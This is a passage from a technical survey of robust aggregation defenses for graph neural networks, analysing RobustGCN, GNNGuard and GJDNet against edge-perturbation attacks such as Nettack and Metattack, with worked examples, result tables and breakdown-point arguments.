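On Products, switching from the GCN to plain PPRGo added 20.7 points, and the Soft Median added 2.3 more. On arXiv, the two gains were 27.2 and 6.0 points. But PPRGo differs from the GCN more than GDC does, so part of its apparent robustness may arise because attacks computed on a GCN transfer poorly to it. Plain PPRGo is very fragile on large graphs when an attacker targets it directly.

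As with the Soft Medoid, the size of the gain depends on the attack loss. When PGD used the tanh margin loss to change 10% of Cora ML's edges, Soft Median GDC was 7.9 points more accurate than plain GDC. With cross-entropy, the gap was only 2.1 points, and Soft Median GDC's accuracy was lower (74.5%, compared with 75.8% under the tanh margin loss). A fairer comparison uses the transferred attack that damages each model most, which was often a greedy attack that flips one edge at a time. On this measure, the Soft Median adds 6.8 points to GDC (73.3% compared with 66.5%) and 7.2 to PPRGo (76.2% compared with 69.0%).

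### Embedding error

Geisler and colleagues also measured how far an attack moves the aggregated vectors. They used PGD to change a quarter of the edges, then compared each node's vector in a GCN with diffusion on the clean and attacked graphs. With the Soft Median at $T = 0.2$, the distance was about 20% smaller than with the GCN's weighted sum. According to the paper's text, they measured this after the first layer, but according to the figure caption, they measured it in the second.

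A 20% reduction is modest for an estimator with the highest possible breakdown point, perhaps because the false messages in actual attacks can lie fairly close to the genuine ones. The Soft Medoid had an even smaller error in this test, but its accuracy under attack was similar to the Soft Median's. The distance a vector moves is therefore only a rough guide to whether its predicted class will change.

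## Weighting neighbors by variance or similarity

The Soft Medoid and the Soft Median give a message less weight if it is far from the other messages in the neighborhood. RobustGCN instead learns a variance for every node and gives less weight to neighbors with a high variance. GNNGuard compares each neighbor with the receiving node and gives less weight to dissimilar neighbors.

### RobustGCN

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Graph Convolutional Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each node's hidden vector with a normal distribution with a mean and a variance for each coordinate. They reasoned that false edges look unusual for the graph, for example because attackers tend to connect nodes from different communities. Unlike a plain vector, a distribution can reflect this through a larger variance.

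Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_u$ be the means of node $u$ and $\mathbf{q}_u$ its variances. The first layer computes both from the node's own features $\mathbf{x}_u$, without using any edges:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_u^{(1)} = \mathrm{ELU}\big(\mathbf{x}_u\mathbf{W}_\mu^{(1)}\big), \qquad \mathbf{q}_u^{(1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{x}_u\mathbf{W}_q^{(1)}\big).$$

The two weight matrices are separate, and the network learns both. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so no variance can be negative. ELU leaves positive values unchanged and flattens negative ones toward −1.

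Each later layer turns the variances into attention weights and then aggregates:

$$\boldsymbol{\alpha}_u = \exp(-\gamma\,\mathbf{q}_u),$$

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\big(\boldsymbol{\mu}_u^{(l-1)} \odot \boldsymbol{\alpha}_u^{(l-1)}\big)\mathbf{W}_\mu^{(l)}\Big),$$

$$\mathbf{q}_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}(v)} \frac{1}{d_u d_v}\big(\mathbf{q}_u^{(l-1)} \odot \boldsymbol{\alpha}_u^{(l-1)} \odot \boldsymbol{\alpha}_u^{(l-1)}\big)\mathbf{W}_q^{(l)}\Big).$$

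The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, so a neighbor can have a high weight in one coordinate and a low weight in another. The second sum uses squared weights because multiplying a random quantity by $w$ multiplies its variance by $w^2$. Adding the variances is correct only if the neighbors' vectors are independent, which Zhu and colleagues assume to keep the computation tractable.

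The parameter $\gamma$ controls how strongly a neighbor's variance reduces its weight. The paper uses $\gamma = 1$, so a variance of 0 gives a weight of 1, a variance of 1 gives 0.37 and a variance of 3 gives 0.05.

The target in the first section's example has three neighbors and one false edge. Suppose that its four genuine messages have a mean of 1 in some coordinate and the false message has a mean of 10. The result depends on which messages have the higher variance:

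| Variance of genuine messages | Variance of false message | Weighted sum | Share from false message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.45 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.82 | 52% |
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 13% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.90 | 89% |

RobustGCN helps if the false neighbor has a higher variance than the genuine ones. If it has a lower variance, its message makes up a larger share of the sum than it would in a GCN.

After the last layer $L$, the network draws a random vector for each node from its distribution:

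$$\mathbf{z}_v = \boldsymbol{\mu}_v^{(L)} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon} \odot \sqrt{\mathbf{q}_v^{(L)}},$$

where each entry of $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ comes from a standard normal distribution. A softmax turns $\mathbf{z}_v$ into class probabilities. Because the randomness is all in $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, gradients can still pass through the means and variances during training.

The training loss also includes a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far each first-layer distribution is from a standard normal distribution. For distributions of this kind, it equals

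$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{v}\sum_{i}\big(\mu_{v,i}^2 + q_{v,i} - 1 - \ln q_{v,i}\big).$$

This term is smallest when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. Without it, the network could set every variance to 0, which would make every attention weight 1 and disable the defense. Zhu and colleagues multiplied this term by 0.0005 and added a penalty of the same strength on the size of the first layer's weights.

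### Original tests of RobustGCN

Zhu and colleagues compared RobustGCN with the GCN and with the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight each neighbor should have but has no defense against attacks. They used Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with 20 labeled nodes per class and averaged over ten runs. On the clean graphs, the three models performed similarly:

| Model | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
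|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81.5 | 70.9 | 79.0 |
| GAT | 83.0 | 72.5 | 79.0 |
| RobustGCN | 82.8 | 71.2 | 79.1 |

They then tested three kinds of attack:

- Random edges: they added between 10% and 100% as many random edges as the graph already had, and trained the models on the result.
- RL-S2V: this attack uses reinforcement learning to choose edge changes at the target. They made up to ten changes per target after training.
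- Nettack: they made up to five changes at the target itself, or up to ten changes elsewhere, and then retrained the models.

RobustGCN was more accurate than both baselines under all three attacks on all three graphs. Zhu and colleagues reported these results in plots, without exact numbers. Under direct Nettack attacks, every model's accuracy fell quickly.

Zhu and colleagues aimed RL-S2V and Nettack only at nodes with more than ten neighbors, which they considered more valuable. Five false edges at such a node carry less than a third of the messages it receives. The tests left out nodes with few neighbors, which make up most of Cora and are easier to overwhelm.

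Zhu and colleagues also varied $\gamma$ while adding random edges to Cora. The network did better with variance-based weights than without them ($\gamma = 0$), and the advantage grew with the number of random edges. Very large values of $\gamma$ reduced accuracy, probably because they also suppressed genuine messages.

In a test of whether the variances respond to attacks, the average first-layer variance of Nettack's targets rose significantly as the attack changed more edges. But the published formula for the first layer does not use the graph's edges, so an edge attack could change these variances only through the weights the network learns in retraining.

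In the released code, the first layer does aggregate over edges, but the variance can then rise for a reason unrelated to suspicious neighbors. Suppose all nodes have the same variance $q$, and the target and its three neighbors have $d = 4$. The sum is $4 \times q/16 = 0.25q$. If an attacker adds five neighbors that each had one link before the attack, the sum rises to $0.28q$ because the formula gives more weight to nodes with few links.

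### GNNGuard

*GNNGUARD* (Zhang and Zitnik, 2020) presents a defense that can be added to almost any GNN. It relies on the observation that the most damaging attacks add edges between nodes with different features and classes.

In each layer, GNNGuard first calculates the cosine similarity between the receiving node $v$ and each neighbor $u$:

$$s_{vu} = \frac{\mathbf{h}_v \cdot \mathbf{h}_u}{\|\mathbf{h}_v\|\,\|\mathbf{h}_u\|}.$$

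The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the first layer, the vectors are the nodes' original features, so two papers with no words in common have a similarity of 0.

The similarities then become weights. If $k_v$ is the number of neighbors with nonzero similarity, the weights are

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{s_{vu}}{\sum_{w \ne v} s_{vw}} \cdot \frac{k_v}{k_v + 1} \quad (u \ne v), \qquad \alpha_{vv} = \frac{1}{k_v + 1}.$$

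The sum runs over the neighbors of $v$, so the node's own message keeps the weight it would have in a plain average, and the neighbors share the rest in proportion to their similarity. For example, if a target node has three genuine neighbors with similarities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 and a false one with 0.05, the false neighbor's weight is 0.047, compared with 0.2 in a plain average.

In the next step, GNNGuard removes edges that are likely to be false. Each edge has two weights, $\alpha_{vu}$ and $\alpha_{uv}$, which usually differ because the two nodes have different neighbors. GNNGuard keeps the edge if

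$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(w_1\alpha_{vu} + w_2\alpha_{uv}) \ge 0.5,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are learned parameters, and otherwise sets the weight to zero.

This rule cannot work as intended in the form that Zhang and Zitnik give. The sigmoid is at least 0.5 exactly when $w_1\alpha_{vu} + w_2\alpha_{uv}$ is at least zero. If both parameters are positive, GNNGuard keeps every edge with positive weights, and if both are negative, it removes every such edge. To remove only edges with low weights, the formula would need a constant term. The rule also provides no useful gradient for ordinary training, because a small change in $w_1$ or $w_2$ almost never changes whether an edge is kept.

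The last step is a memory that carries some of the previous layer's weights over to the current one. If $\hat{\alpha}_{vu}^{(l)}$ is the weight after pruning, the final weight is

$$\omega_{vu}^{(l)} = \beta\,\omega_{vu}^{(l-1)} + (1-\beta)\,\hat{\alpha}_{vu}^{(l)}.$$

The network learns $\beta$, which lies between 0 and 1, during training. In the first layer, $\beta$ is 0. Zhang and Zitnik added the memory because removing many edges at once can make training unstable. GNNGuard multiplies each message by $\omega_{vu}^{(l)}$, and the underlying GNN aggregates the results as usual.

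### Original tests of GNNGuard

Zhang and Zitnik added GNNGuard to five types of GNN, including the GCN and GAT, and trained them on attacked graphs. They used Cora, Citeseer, a part of arXiv with 31,971 nodes, and a network of 22,552 human proteins, where the task was to predict which diseases a protein may cause.

They used Nettack in two ways. In the direct attack, the budget was equal to the target's degree. In the indirect attack, Nettack changed edges at five of the target's neighbors, with a budget equal to each neighbor's degree. The third attack, Metattack, changed 20% of all edges. These are the results for the GCN, as percentages:

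| Graph | Attack | No defense | GCN-Jaccard | RobustGCN | SVD-GCN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Direct | 25.0 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| | Indirect | 41.0 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 42.5 | 66.5 |
| | Metattack | 57.8 | 68.4 | 57.1 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Citeseer | Direct | 17.5 | 43.5 | 23.0 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| | Indirect | 43.5 | 67.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 74.5 |
| | Metattack | 60.1 | 64.6 | 58.3 | 66.8 | 68.1 |
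| arXiv (part) | Direct | 23.5 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| | Indirect | 54.5 | 61.5 | 62.0 | 44.5 | 72.5 |
| | Metattack | 41.0 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 44.4 |
| Proteins | Direct | 21.5 | 34.0 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 43.0 |
| | Indirect | 47.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 46.0 | 65.5 |
| | Metattack | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 49.3 | 53.9 |

GNNGuard had the highest accuracy in every row. Across all five GNNs and all four graphs, it beat the best other defense by an average of 15.3 percentage points under the direct attack, but by only 1.8 points under Metattack. Zhang and Zitnik write that GNNGuard won 19 of the 20 comparisons under Metattack, but their full table shows 17.

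RobustGCN did well only against indirect attacks. Under the direct attack on Cora, it was less accurate than the undefended GCN. Zhang and Zitnik suggest that it cannot compensate for many false edges at the same node. Chen and colleagues had found a small advantage for RobustGCN in their direct attacks, so the setup seems to matter. Still, it gave little protection in either test.

Zhang and Zitnik write that GNNGuard restored accuracy to the level before the attack. This overstates its performance against direct attacks, because the accuracies before and after the attack were measured on different nodes. The GCN's 82.6% accuracy on the clean Cora graph is an average over the whole test set. The Nettack results come from 40 targets that had all been classified correctly before the attack, so their starting accuracy was 100%. GNNGuard's 70.5% therefore means that about 30% of the targets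 ended up misclassified. The difference in nodes also explains why GNNGuard sometimes appears more accurate under attack than on the clean graph, as with one of the GNNs on Citeseer (77.5% under attack and 72.7% clean).

GNNGuard's benefit grew with the size of the attack. It raised the GCN's accuracy from 77.1% to 77.6% when Metattack changed 5% of Cora's edges, and from 53.1% to 72.9% when Metattack changed 25%. On clean graphs, GNNGuard changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

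In one example, Zhang and Zitnik used Nettack to attack a computer science paper about internet technology that had four citation links. Nettack added four false links to papers about artificial intelligence, and a GNN trained on the altered graph assigned the paper to that topic. With GNNGuard, the network assigned it to the correct topic with a probability of 49%, down from 54% before the attack.

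They also removed parts of GNNGuard and repeated the direct attack on arXiv. Averaged over the five GNNs, removing the pruning lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, and removing the memory lowered it by 2.4 points. Ngo and colleagues, who use GNNGuard as the rule-based defense in their 2026 benchmark, attribute its robustness to the neighbor weights and the memory. The ablation suggests the memory contributes much less than the pruning.

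### Differences in the released code

Mujkanovic and colleagues followed the authors' own code when they tested both defenses, and they document where it departs from the papers.

The differences between RobustGCN's paper and its code are fairly small. The code uses the node features as both the initial means and the initial variances. Each layer multiplies them by the weight matrices, applies ELU and ReLU, calculates the attention weights and then aggregates. The first layer therefore already combines messages from neighbors, while in the paper it uses only the node's own features. A two-layer network aggregates twice in the code but only once in a literal reading of the paper. Zhu and colleagues call their code a "sample implementation."

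The GNNGuard code differs more from its paper. It has no learned pruning, because the authors disabled that step. Each layer instead works as follows:

1. It sets every cosine similarity below 0.1 to zero, which removes the edge.
2. It rescales the remaining similarities so that they add up to one for each node.
3. It adds a weight of $1/(k+1)$ for the node's own message, where $k$ is the number of remaining neighbors.
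4. It replaces every nonzero weight $x$ by $e^x$.
5. It mixes the result with the previous layer's weights, using a learned parameter.

The GCN's usual degree normalization follows.

The exponential in step 4 makes the weights much more similar. It maps the remaining weights, which lie between 0 and 1, to values between 1 and $e \approx 2.7$. No remaining message can therefore have more than about 2.7 times the weight of another until the code mixes in the previous layer and applies the degree normalization, so most of the weighting scheme's effect comes from the fixed cutoff at 0.1.

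Suppose that the false neighbor in the earlier example has a similarity of 0.12, just above the cutoff. The table compares each message's share of the total weight under the paper's formula, without its pruning step, and after step 4 of the code:

| Message | Similarity | Share in paper | Share in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine neighbor | 0.30 | 26.1% | 21.7% |
| Genuine neighbor | 0.30 | 26.1% | 21.7% |
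| Genuine neighbor | 0.20 | 17.4% | 19.5% |
| False neighbor | 0.12 | 10.4% | 17.9% |
| Target's own message | – | 20.0% | 19.2% |

The paper's formula halves the false neighbor's weight relative to a plain average, while the code barely changes it. If the similarity were 0.09, the code would remove the message. In practice, GNNGuard is therefore close to an ordinary GCN on a graph without its most dissimilar edges. The final degree normalization also restores the extra weight that a GCN gives to neighbors with few links. GCN-Jaccard also removes dissimilar edges, but only once, before training, while GNNGuard checks them again in the second layer.

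The cutoff does help when features can be negative, as on arXiv. If two neighbors have similarities of 0.5 and −0.4, which sum to 0.1, the paper's formula would give them weights of 3.3 and −2.7. The code avoids this by setting the negative similarity to zero.

Zhang and Zitnik describe GNNGuard as learning how to weight edges, but the released code excludes the first four steps from training, so the only part of the weighting the network can learn is how much of the previous layer's edge weights to keep.

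The Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), a software library for testing attacks and defenses, implements GNNGuard without the memory. It passes the reweighted graph from one layer to the next, so an edge removed in the first layer cannot return in the second. Users can switch on the learned pruning, but no gradient reaches its parameters, so they keep their random starting values.

The library also calculates the similarity between every pair of nodes, although Zhang and Zitnik's GNNGuard needs only the pairs that an edge connects. For the full arXiv graph, a table of all these similarities would have about 29 billion entries and take up 115 GB at four bytes per entry. GNNGuard's own running time grows only linearly with the number of edges.

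### Why both have a low breakdown point

Neither paper calculates a breakdown point. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes most defenses for GNNs as heuristics without guarantees, and reviewers made the same criticism of GNNGuard. The formulas imply that a single false message can move either method's aggregate arbitrarily far. Both methods therefore have an addition breakdown point of $1/(n+1)$, the same as the mean's.

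In RobustGCN, a false neighbor with mean $\mu$ and variance $q$ adds an amount proportional to

$$\mu\,e^{-\gamma q}.$$

This expression resembles the one in the Soft Medoid's proof, where the weight falls exponentially with distance. If the variance were always proportional to the mean, with $q = c\mu$ for some constant $c > 0$, the expression would be at most $1/(e\gamma c)$, which would limit the damage a single message could do.

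But the mean and the variance come from separate weight matrices. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Cora, each node had 1,433 features and 16 first-layer variances. Many changes to the features therefore leave every variance the same, and some of these changes increase the mean unless the weights for the mean are linear combinations of those for the variances. An attacker who could choose the features freely could then make the mean arbitrarily large without changing the attention weight.

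The variance also doesn't measure whether a neighbor disagrees with the rest of the neighborhood. A neighbor's first-layer variance depends only on its own features, so it is the same whether the neighbor is linked to papers on its own topic or another. The formula for the combined variance doesn't include the means either. If four messages have a mean of 1 and the fifth has a mean of 10, the combined variance is the same as if all five had a mean of 1. An ordinary paper on the wrong topic can therefore have a low variance and a high weight.

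The KL term makes extreme messages less likely by penalizing large means, but it is only one part of the training loss and does not set a limit.

GNNGuard is vulnerable to very long vectors because cosine similarity ignores length. Multiplying a neighbor's vector by 1,000 leaves its similarity unchanged. If the vector points in the same direction as the receiver's, the similarity is 1, and the paper's formula gives the neighbor a weight of at least $1/(k_v+1)$, which is the weight of the receiver's own message. The aggregate then grows in proportion to the length of the false vector. Pruning doesn't prevent this, because it also depends only on the similarities.

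A long message in exactly the receiver's direction may be harmless, since it stretches the aggregate without turning it. One at an angle is more dangerous. Suppose the receiver and its three genuine neighbors all have the vector (1, 0), and a false neighbor has (5, 8.66), which is ten times as long and points 60 degrees away. Its similarity to the receiver is 0.5. With the paper's weights and no pruning, GNNGuard's aggregate is (1.46, 0.99), which points 34 degrees away from the genuine vectors. This is a little better than a plain average, which would point 44 degrees away. If the false vector were 100 times as long as the genuine ones, GNNGuard's aggregate would point 56 degrees away. The released code's cutoff lets through even a vector at an angle of 84 degrees.

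Edge attackers cannot create such vectors because they have to choose among existing nodes. In a citation network, the length of a paper's feature vector is the square root of the number of different words recorded for it, so a paper with four times as many words has a vector only twice as long. Both methods have a low breakdown point and therefore lack the worst-case guarantee of a median, but they may still withstand the attacks that are possible on a real graph.

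### The case for using similarity

Unlike a median or any other estimator that treats all messages alike, GNNGuard can also succeed when false messages outnumber genuine ones, because it compares each neighbor with the receiver, whose original features stay the same. If a target has three genuine neighbors and ten false ones, and only the false ones have similarities below 0.1, the released code removes all ten in the first layer. The comparison is less reliable in the second layer, because an attack may already have changed the receiver's vector.

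The assumption that false neighbors are dissimilar also fits the attacks researchers had used, which tended to link dissimilar nodes, as Mujkanovic and colleagues note. More recently, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GJDNet*, compared the feature similarity of edges before and after the Min-Max attack and found that, on graphs where similar nodes tend to be linked, the attack added edges between dissimilar nodes.

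But attackers had no reason to avoid linking dissimilar nodes if the target model did not check for similarity. In the NeurIPS reviews of *GNNGuard* (2020), one reviewer pointed out that an attacker who knew about the defense could prefer false edges between similar nodes, for example by adding a term to Metattack's loss, and wanted to see this tested before trusting the defense. Zhang and Zitnik's paper does not include such a test, although Mujkanovic and colleagues later attacked GNNGuard directly.

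Several reviewers also objected that GNNGuard depends on homophily, and Cui and colleagues' measurements support this concern. On graphs where linked nodes tend to be different, Min-Max added edges between similar nodes. GNNGuard's rule would give these false edges more weight than many genuine ones.

Zhang and Zitnik propose a different similarity measure for such graphs, based on counts of small patterns such as triangles around each node. They tested it on artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in which a node's class depended on its position in the structure. Under a direct Nettack attack, GNNGuard reached 71.5% to 77.5% accuracy, compared with 32.5% to 45.0% without a defense and at most 57.5% for RobustGCN. One drawback is that an edge attack can change these pattern counts, whereas it cannot change ordinary node features.

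### RobustGCN as a baseline in 2026

Cui and colleagues also used RobustGCN as a baseline for their own defense, GJDNet. They tested both on eight graphs against the Min-Max attack, which changed up to 25% of the edges. Similar nodes tend to be linked in the first four graphs below, but not in the last four. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over ten runs.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, 25% | RobustGCN, clean | RobustGCN, 25% | GJDNet, 25% |
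|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 | 73.9 | 84.2 | 74.5 | 77.7 |
| Citeseer | 72.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| PubMed | 85.9 | 62.5 | 86.0 | 62.7 | 68.0 |
| Amazon Photo | 86.7 | 64.5 | 92.9 | 71.4 | 74.9 |
| Cornell | 34.2 | 30.1 | 38.8 | 31.2 | 46.5 |
| Texas | 46.4 | 41.6 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 60.5 |
| Wisconsin | 40.5 | 36.5 | 44.6 | 41.3 | 57.2 |
| Actor | 26.1 | 25.0 | 26.8 | 25.5 | 28.6 |

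In these tests, RobustGCN was more accurate than the GCN on every graph, both clean and attacked, but it was hardly more robust. The attack reduced its accuracy by 9.7 points on Cora and 23.3 on PubMed, compared with 9.4 and 23.4 for the GCN. On Amazon Photo, RobustGCN led by nearly seven points under attack, but most of that lead was already there on the clean graph.

GJDNet extends similarity weighting by projecting the node features into three smaller spaces and calculating cosine similarities in each, so that a false neighbor may affect only some of the spaces. Within each space, it ignores neighbors whose similarity is unusually high or low for that neighborhood. Excluding both kinds makes the filter usable on graphs without homophily. GJDNet also trains the network to keep the classes in compact, well-separated regions.

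When Min-Max changed 5% of the edges, removing the filter lowered GJDNet's accuracy from 85.5% to 83.5% on Cora and from 59.3% to 51.2% on Wisconsin. But the filter needs enough neighbors to establish what is typical. Cui and colleagues got the best results on Cora by applying it only to nodes with at least seven neighbors, while the average Cora node has about four. On PubMed at the highest attack level, SimPGCN reached 77.1% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for GJDNet.

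## From a bounded aggregate to a correct label

The breakdown point describes a single aggregation, but a user of the network needs the right label at the end. The case for robust aggregation gets from one to the other in five steps:

1. False edges bring in messages that are outliers among the genuine ones.
2. These messages are a minority in each neighborhood.
3. An estimator with a high breakdown point therefore has a bounded error.
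4. The error stays bounded through the later layers.
5. A bounded error leaves the predicted label unchanged.

Only the bounded error of a single aggregation is a theorem. The rest depends on the graph, the attack and the trained network.

### How far away a false message can be

The breakdown proofs let false messages grow without limit, but messages in a real network have a limited length. For example, *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every node's feature vector has length at most some constant $B$. If the first layer's weights stretch a vector by a factor of at most $M$, then every first-layer message has length at most $BM$, and any two are at most $2BM$ apart.

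This limits the damage to an ordinary mean as well. Suppose that a node has $n$ clean messages with mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, and that the attacker adds $m$ false messages $\mathbf{y}_1, \dots, \mathbf{y}_m$ that all lie within distance $D$ of $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$. The mean then moves by

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\mathbf{y}_j - \bar{\mathbf{x}})\Big\| \ \le\ \frac{mD}{n+m}.$$

With five clean messages, one false message can move the mean by at most $D/6$, and four can move it by at most $4D/9$. The error of the mean is therefore finite for any number of false edges. The infinite error that distinguishes the mean from the median requires arbitrarily large messages, which no real graph contains.

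The mean and the median still differ in the size of their errors, because the mean's error depends on how far away the false messages are and the median's depends on how spread out the clean ones are. For the clean messages 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, a single false message moves the median by at most 0.05. It moves the mean by more than that only if it is more than 0.3 away from 1.0. If it is closer, the mean is more accurate. With four false messages at the same point, the median is more accurate only if they are more than 0.45 away from 1.0.

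Both groups that introduced the argument anticipated this objection. Geisler and colleagues replied in 2020 that an attacker who wants a strong effect will probably choose nodes with very different embeddings. Chen and colleagues concede that no node has an infinite value, but argue that a "rather different" value is enough to mislead a GCN. They cite their own test, in which one inserted edge could change about 80% of predictions.

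That test showed how fragile a GCN is, but it did not measure how far the false messages were from the genuine ones. A fairly ordinary message could flip a prediction with a narrow margin, especially since the GCN gives extra weight to nodes with few links. Geisler and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They plotted one node's messages after Nettack had made 17, 29 and 50 changes, and the false messages formed a compact group of outliers. But this is one example, the changes far outnumber the neighbors of most nodes in a citation network, and Nettack had chosen the edges to mislead a GCN.

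### Nearby outliers

An attacker who knows that the model uses a robust estimator has a reason to choose less extreme messages. Geisler and colleagues describe the trade-off for the Soft Medoid in their 2020 appendix. A false message close to the clean ones gets a larger weight but has less room to pull the estimate away. The most damaging position is at an intermediate distance. The table shows this for the five clean messages and one false message, with $T = 1$ for both soft estimators.

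| Position of false message | Mean | Median | Soft Medoid | Soft Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 1.050 | 1.025 | 1.086 |
| 3 | 1.333 | 1.050 | 1.018 | 1.068 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1.050 | 1.017 | 1.023 |
| 10 | 2.500 | 1.050 | 1.017 | 1.006 |

The Soft Median's error is about 14 times as large when the false message is at 2 as when it is at 10. The error peaks at 0.086, when the false message is near 2.1.

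The outlier argument is weakest in the row for 1.3. The six messages are evenly spaced around 1.05, so the false message does not stand out from the others. Every estimator that treats deviations above and below the center alike must return 1.05, so the robust estimators have no advantage over the mean.

In the simulated bias curves that Geisler and colleagues published in 2020, a high-temperature Soft Medoid had lower bias than the exact medoid when false points were 1,000 units away, but could have higher bias when they were 10 units away. They repeated the simulation in 2021 with the Soft Median and found that it could have lower error than its hard counterpart.

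These curves understate the maximum bias because each one uses a single fixed distance. If all the clean points were in one place, the most damaging distance for the Soft Medoid would be between 1 and 1.3 times $T/(n-m)$. With $n = 30$ clean points and $m = 20$ false ones, that distance is about 12 for $T = 100$ and about 1.2 for $T = 10$. Curves at distances of 10 and 1,000 can therefore miss the worst case for many temperatures.

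Geisler and colleagues add that the bias cannot be very high if the false points are close to the clean ones. The same is true of the mean, whose error is at most $mD/(n+m)$. From the simulation, they conclude only that the Soft Medoid can help with bounded perturbations if the temperature is suitable and the false share is "sufficiently small", which is a stricter condition than the breakdown theorem's share below one half.

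### Keeping a clean majority

The breakdown guarantee requires clean messages to outnumber false ones. A node with $k$ neighbors has $k+1$ clean messages because it counts its own. If an attacker adds $k$ false edges, the clean messages still outnumber the false ones by one. An attack whose budget is at most the target's degree therefore cannot break an unweighted median in the first layer.

A global budget gives no such protection, because the attacker can concentrate the edges on the weakest nodes. A 5% budget on the smaller Cora graph is 253 edges. If each false edge joins two targets of different classes, it delivers a false message to both, so 253 edges deliver 506 false messages. A node with two neighbors has three clean messages, so three false ones are enough to break its median. The attacker could do this at 168 such nodes, almost 7% of the graph's nodes. More than a third of Cora's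 nodes have two neighbors or fewer, so the attacker has enough targets.

When edges are weighted, false edges can carry most of the weight even if they are outnumbered by clean ones. Geisler and colleagues prove the weighted version of their theorem by replacing each message with identical copies in proportion to its weight, so a message with weight 0.1 becomes one copy and a message with weight 0.3 becomes three. A false message with a large weight therefore counts as several messages.

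This matters in ordinary neighborhoods under GCN weights. Suppose that a target has four neighbors, each of which also has four neighbors, and that an attacker links the target to four nodes that had one neighbor each. The five clean messages, including the target's own, have a total weight of 0.71, and the four false ones have 0.77. With a budget equal to the target's original degree, the attacker has given the false messages more than half of the weight. If all messages had equal weight, the clean ones would have held the majority, five to four.

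Graph diffusion gives the estimator more inputs but makes the majority condition harder to check. The theorem applies to the weights after diffusion, and a single false edge can change many of them. The proof by Geisler and colleagues takes the weights as given, so it does not establish how many edges an attacker would have to change to control half of the total weight.

Deletions also weaken the clean majority, by removing clean messages. Chen and colleagues left deletions out of their breakdown analysis because removing messages cannot make a mean infinite, but deletions and insertions differ much less in their effect on a median.

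Removing the $k$ lowest messages moves a median exactly as far as adding $k$ very high ones, provided that $k$ is smaller than the number of clean messages. Each change shifts the middle of the sorted list by half a place. In the five-message example, deleting 0.8 or adding an outlier at 10 gives a median of 1.05. Deleting both 0.8 and 0.9 or adding two outliers gives 1.10. The attacker cannot delete the node's own message, which slightly limits the possible deletions. Still, a median removes most of the advantage that insertions have over deletions against a mean, which may partly explain why later attacks on defended models relied more on deletions.

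### The size of the bound

If clean messages are in the majority, the error of a median, a Soft Medoid or a Soft Median is finite. This part of the argument is sound, but a finite error can still be large.

Geisler and colleagues derive an analytic bound on the Soft Medoid's error in a step in the appendix of their 2020 paper, although they describe such a bound as out of scope in the main text. If the clean estimate is at the origin and the longest clean message has length $R$, the estimate should move by at most $(n+1)R$ when an attacker replaces just under half of the $n$ messages. They call this guarantee "rather loose."

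In the five-message example, $R$ is 0.2 and the bound is 1.2. Replacing two messages can move the median by at most 0.2, so the bound is six times the true maximum. The ordinary mean does at least as well as this bound if both replacements lie within 2.85 of the clean mean. The bound also grows with the number of messages, although a larger neighborhood should make an estimate more reliable. With 64 messages, as in the diffusion experiments, the bound is 65 times the length of the longest clean message.

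The bound can also fail for the Soft Medoid. It requires the estimate's total distance to the messages to be no larger than the origin's. The exact geometric median always meets this condition because it minimizes total distance. Geisler and colleagues check the condition for the Soft Medoid only in the limit of infinitely distant outliers, and it can fail at finite distances. With $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, replacing 0.8 and 0.9 with two messages at 10 moves the estimate by 3.66, about three times the bound. The breakdown theorem still holds because it concerns only very large distances.

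### Errors in later layers

According to Geisler and colleagues, the finite bias of the Soft Medoid gives a robustness guarantee for the embeddings in each layer. The theorem behind this assumes that most messages are unchanged from the clean set, which may not be true after the first layer.

Suppose a target has four neighbors and the attacker adds one false edge at each of them, but none at the target. In the first layer, no neighborhood is close to having a false majority. In the second, all four messages from the neighbors differ from their clean versions. If every changed message counts as corrupted, four of the target's five inputs are corrupted and the breakdown theorem no longer applies. Chen and colleagues use the same mechanism, which they call "cascading failures", to explain indirect attacks on a GCN.

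The changes may each be small, however, and a coordinate-wise median allows one to keep track of them. Let $\delta_l$ be the largest change in any coordinate of any node's vector after layer $l$, with $\delta_0 = 0$ because an edge attack leaves the features alone. The layer's weight matrix can multiply earlier changes by at most $s_l$, the largest sum of absolute values in any of its columns. If no message moves by more than some amount, neither does their median. False edges in the same layer add at most $b_l$, the largest maximum bias of the median at any node. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero cannot increase the change, so

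$$\delta_l \ \le\ b_l + s_l\,\delta_{l-1}.$$

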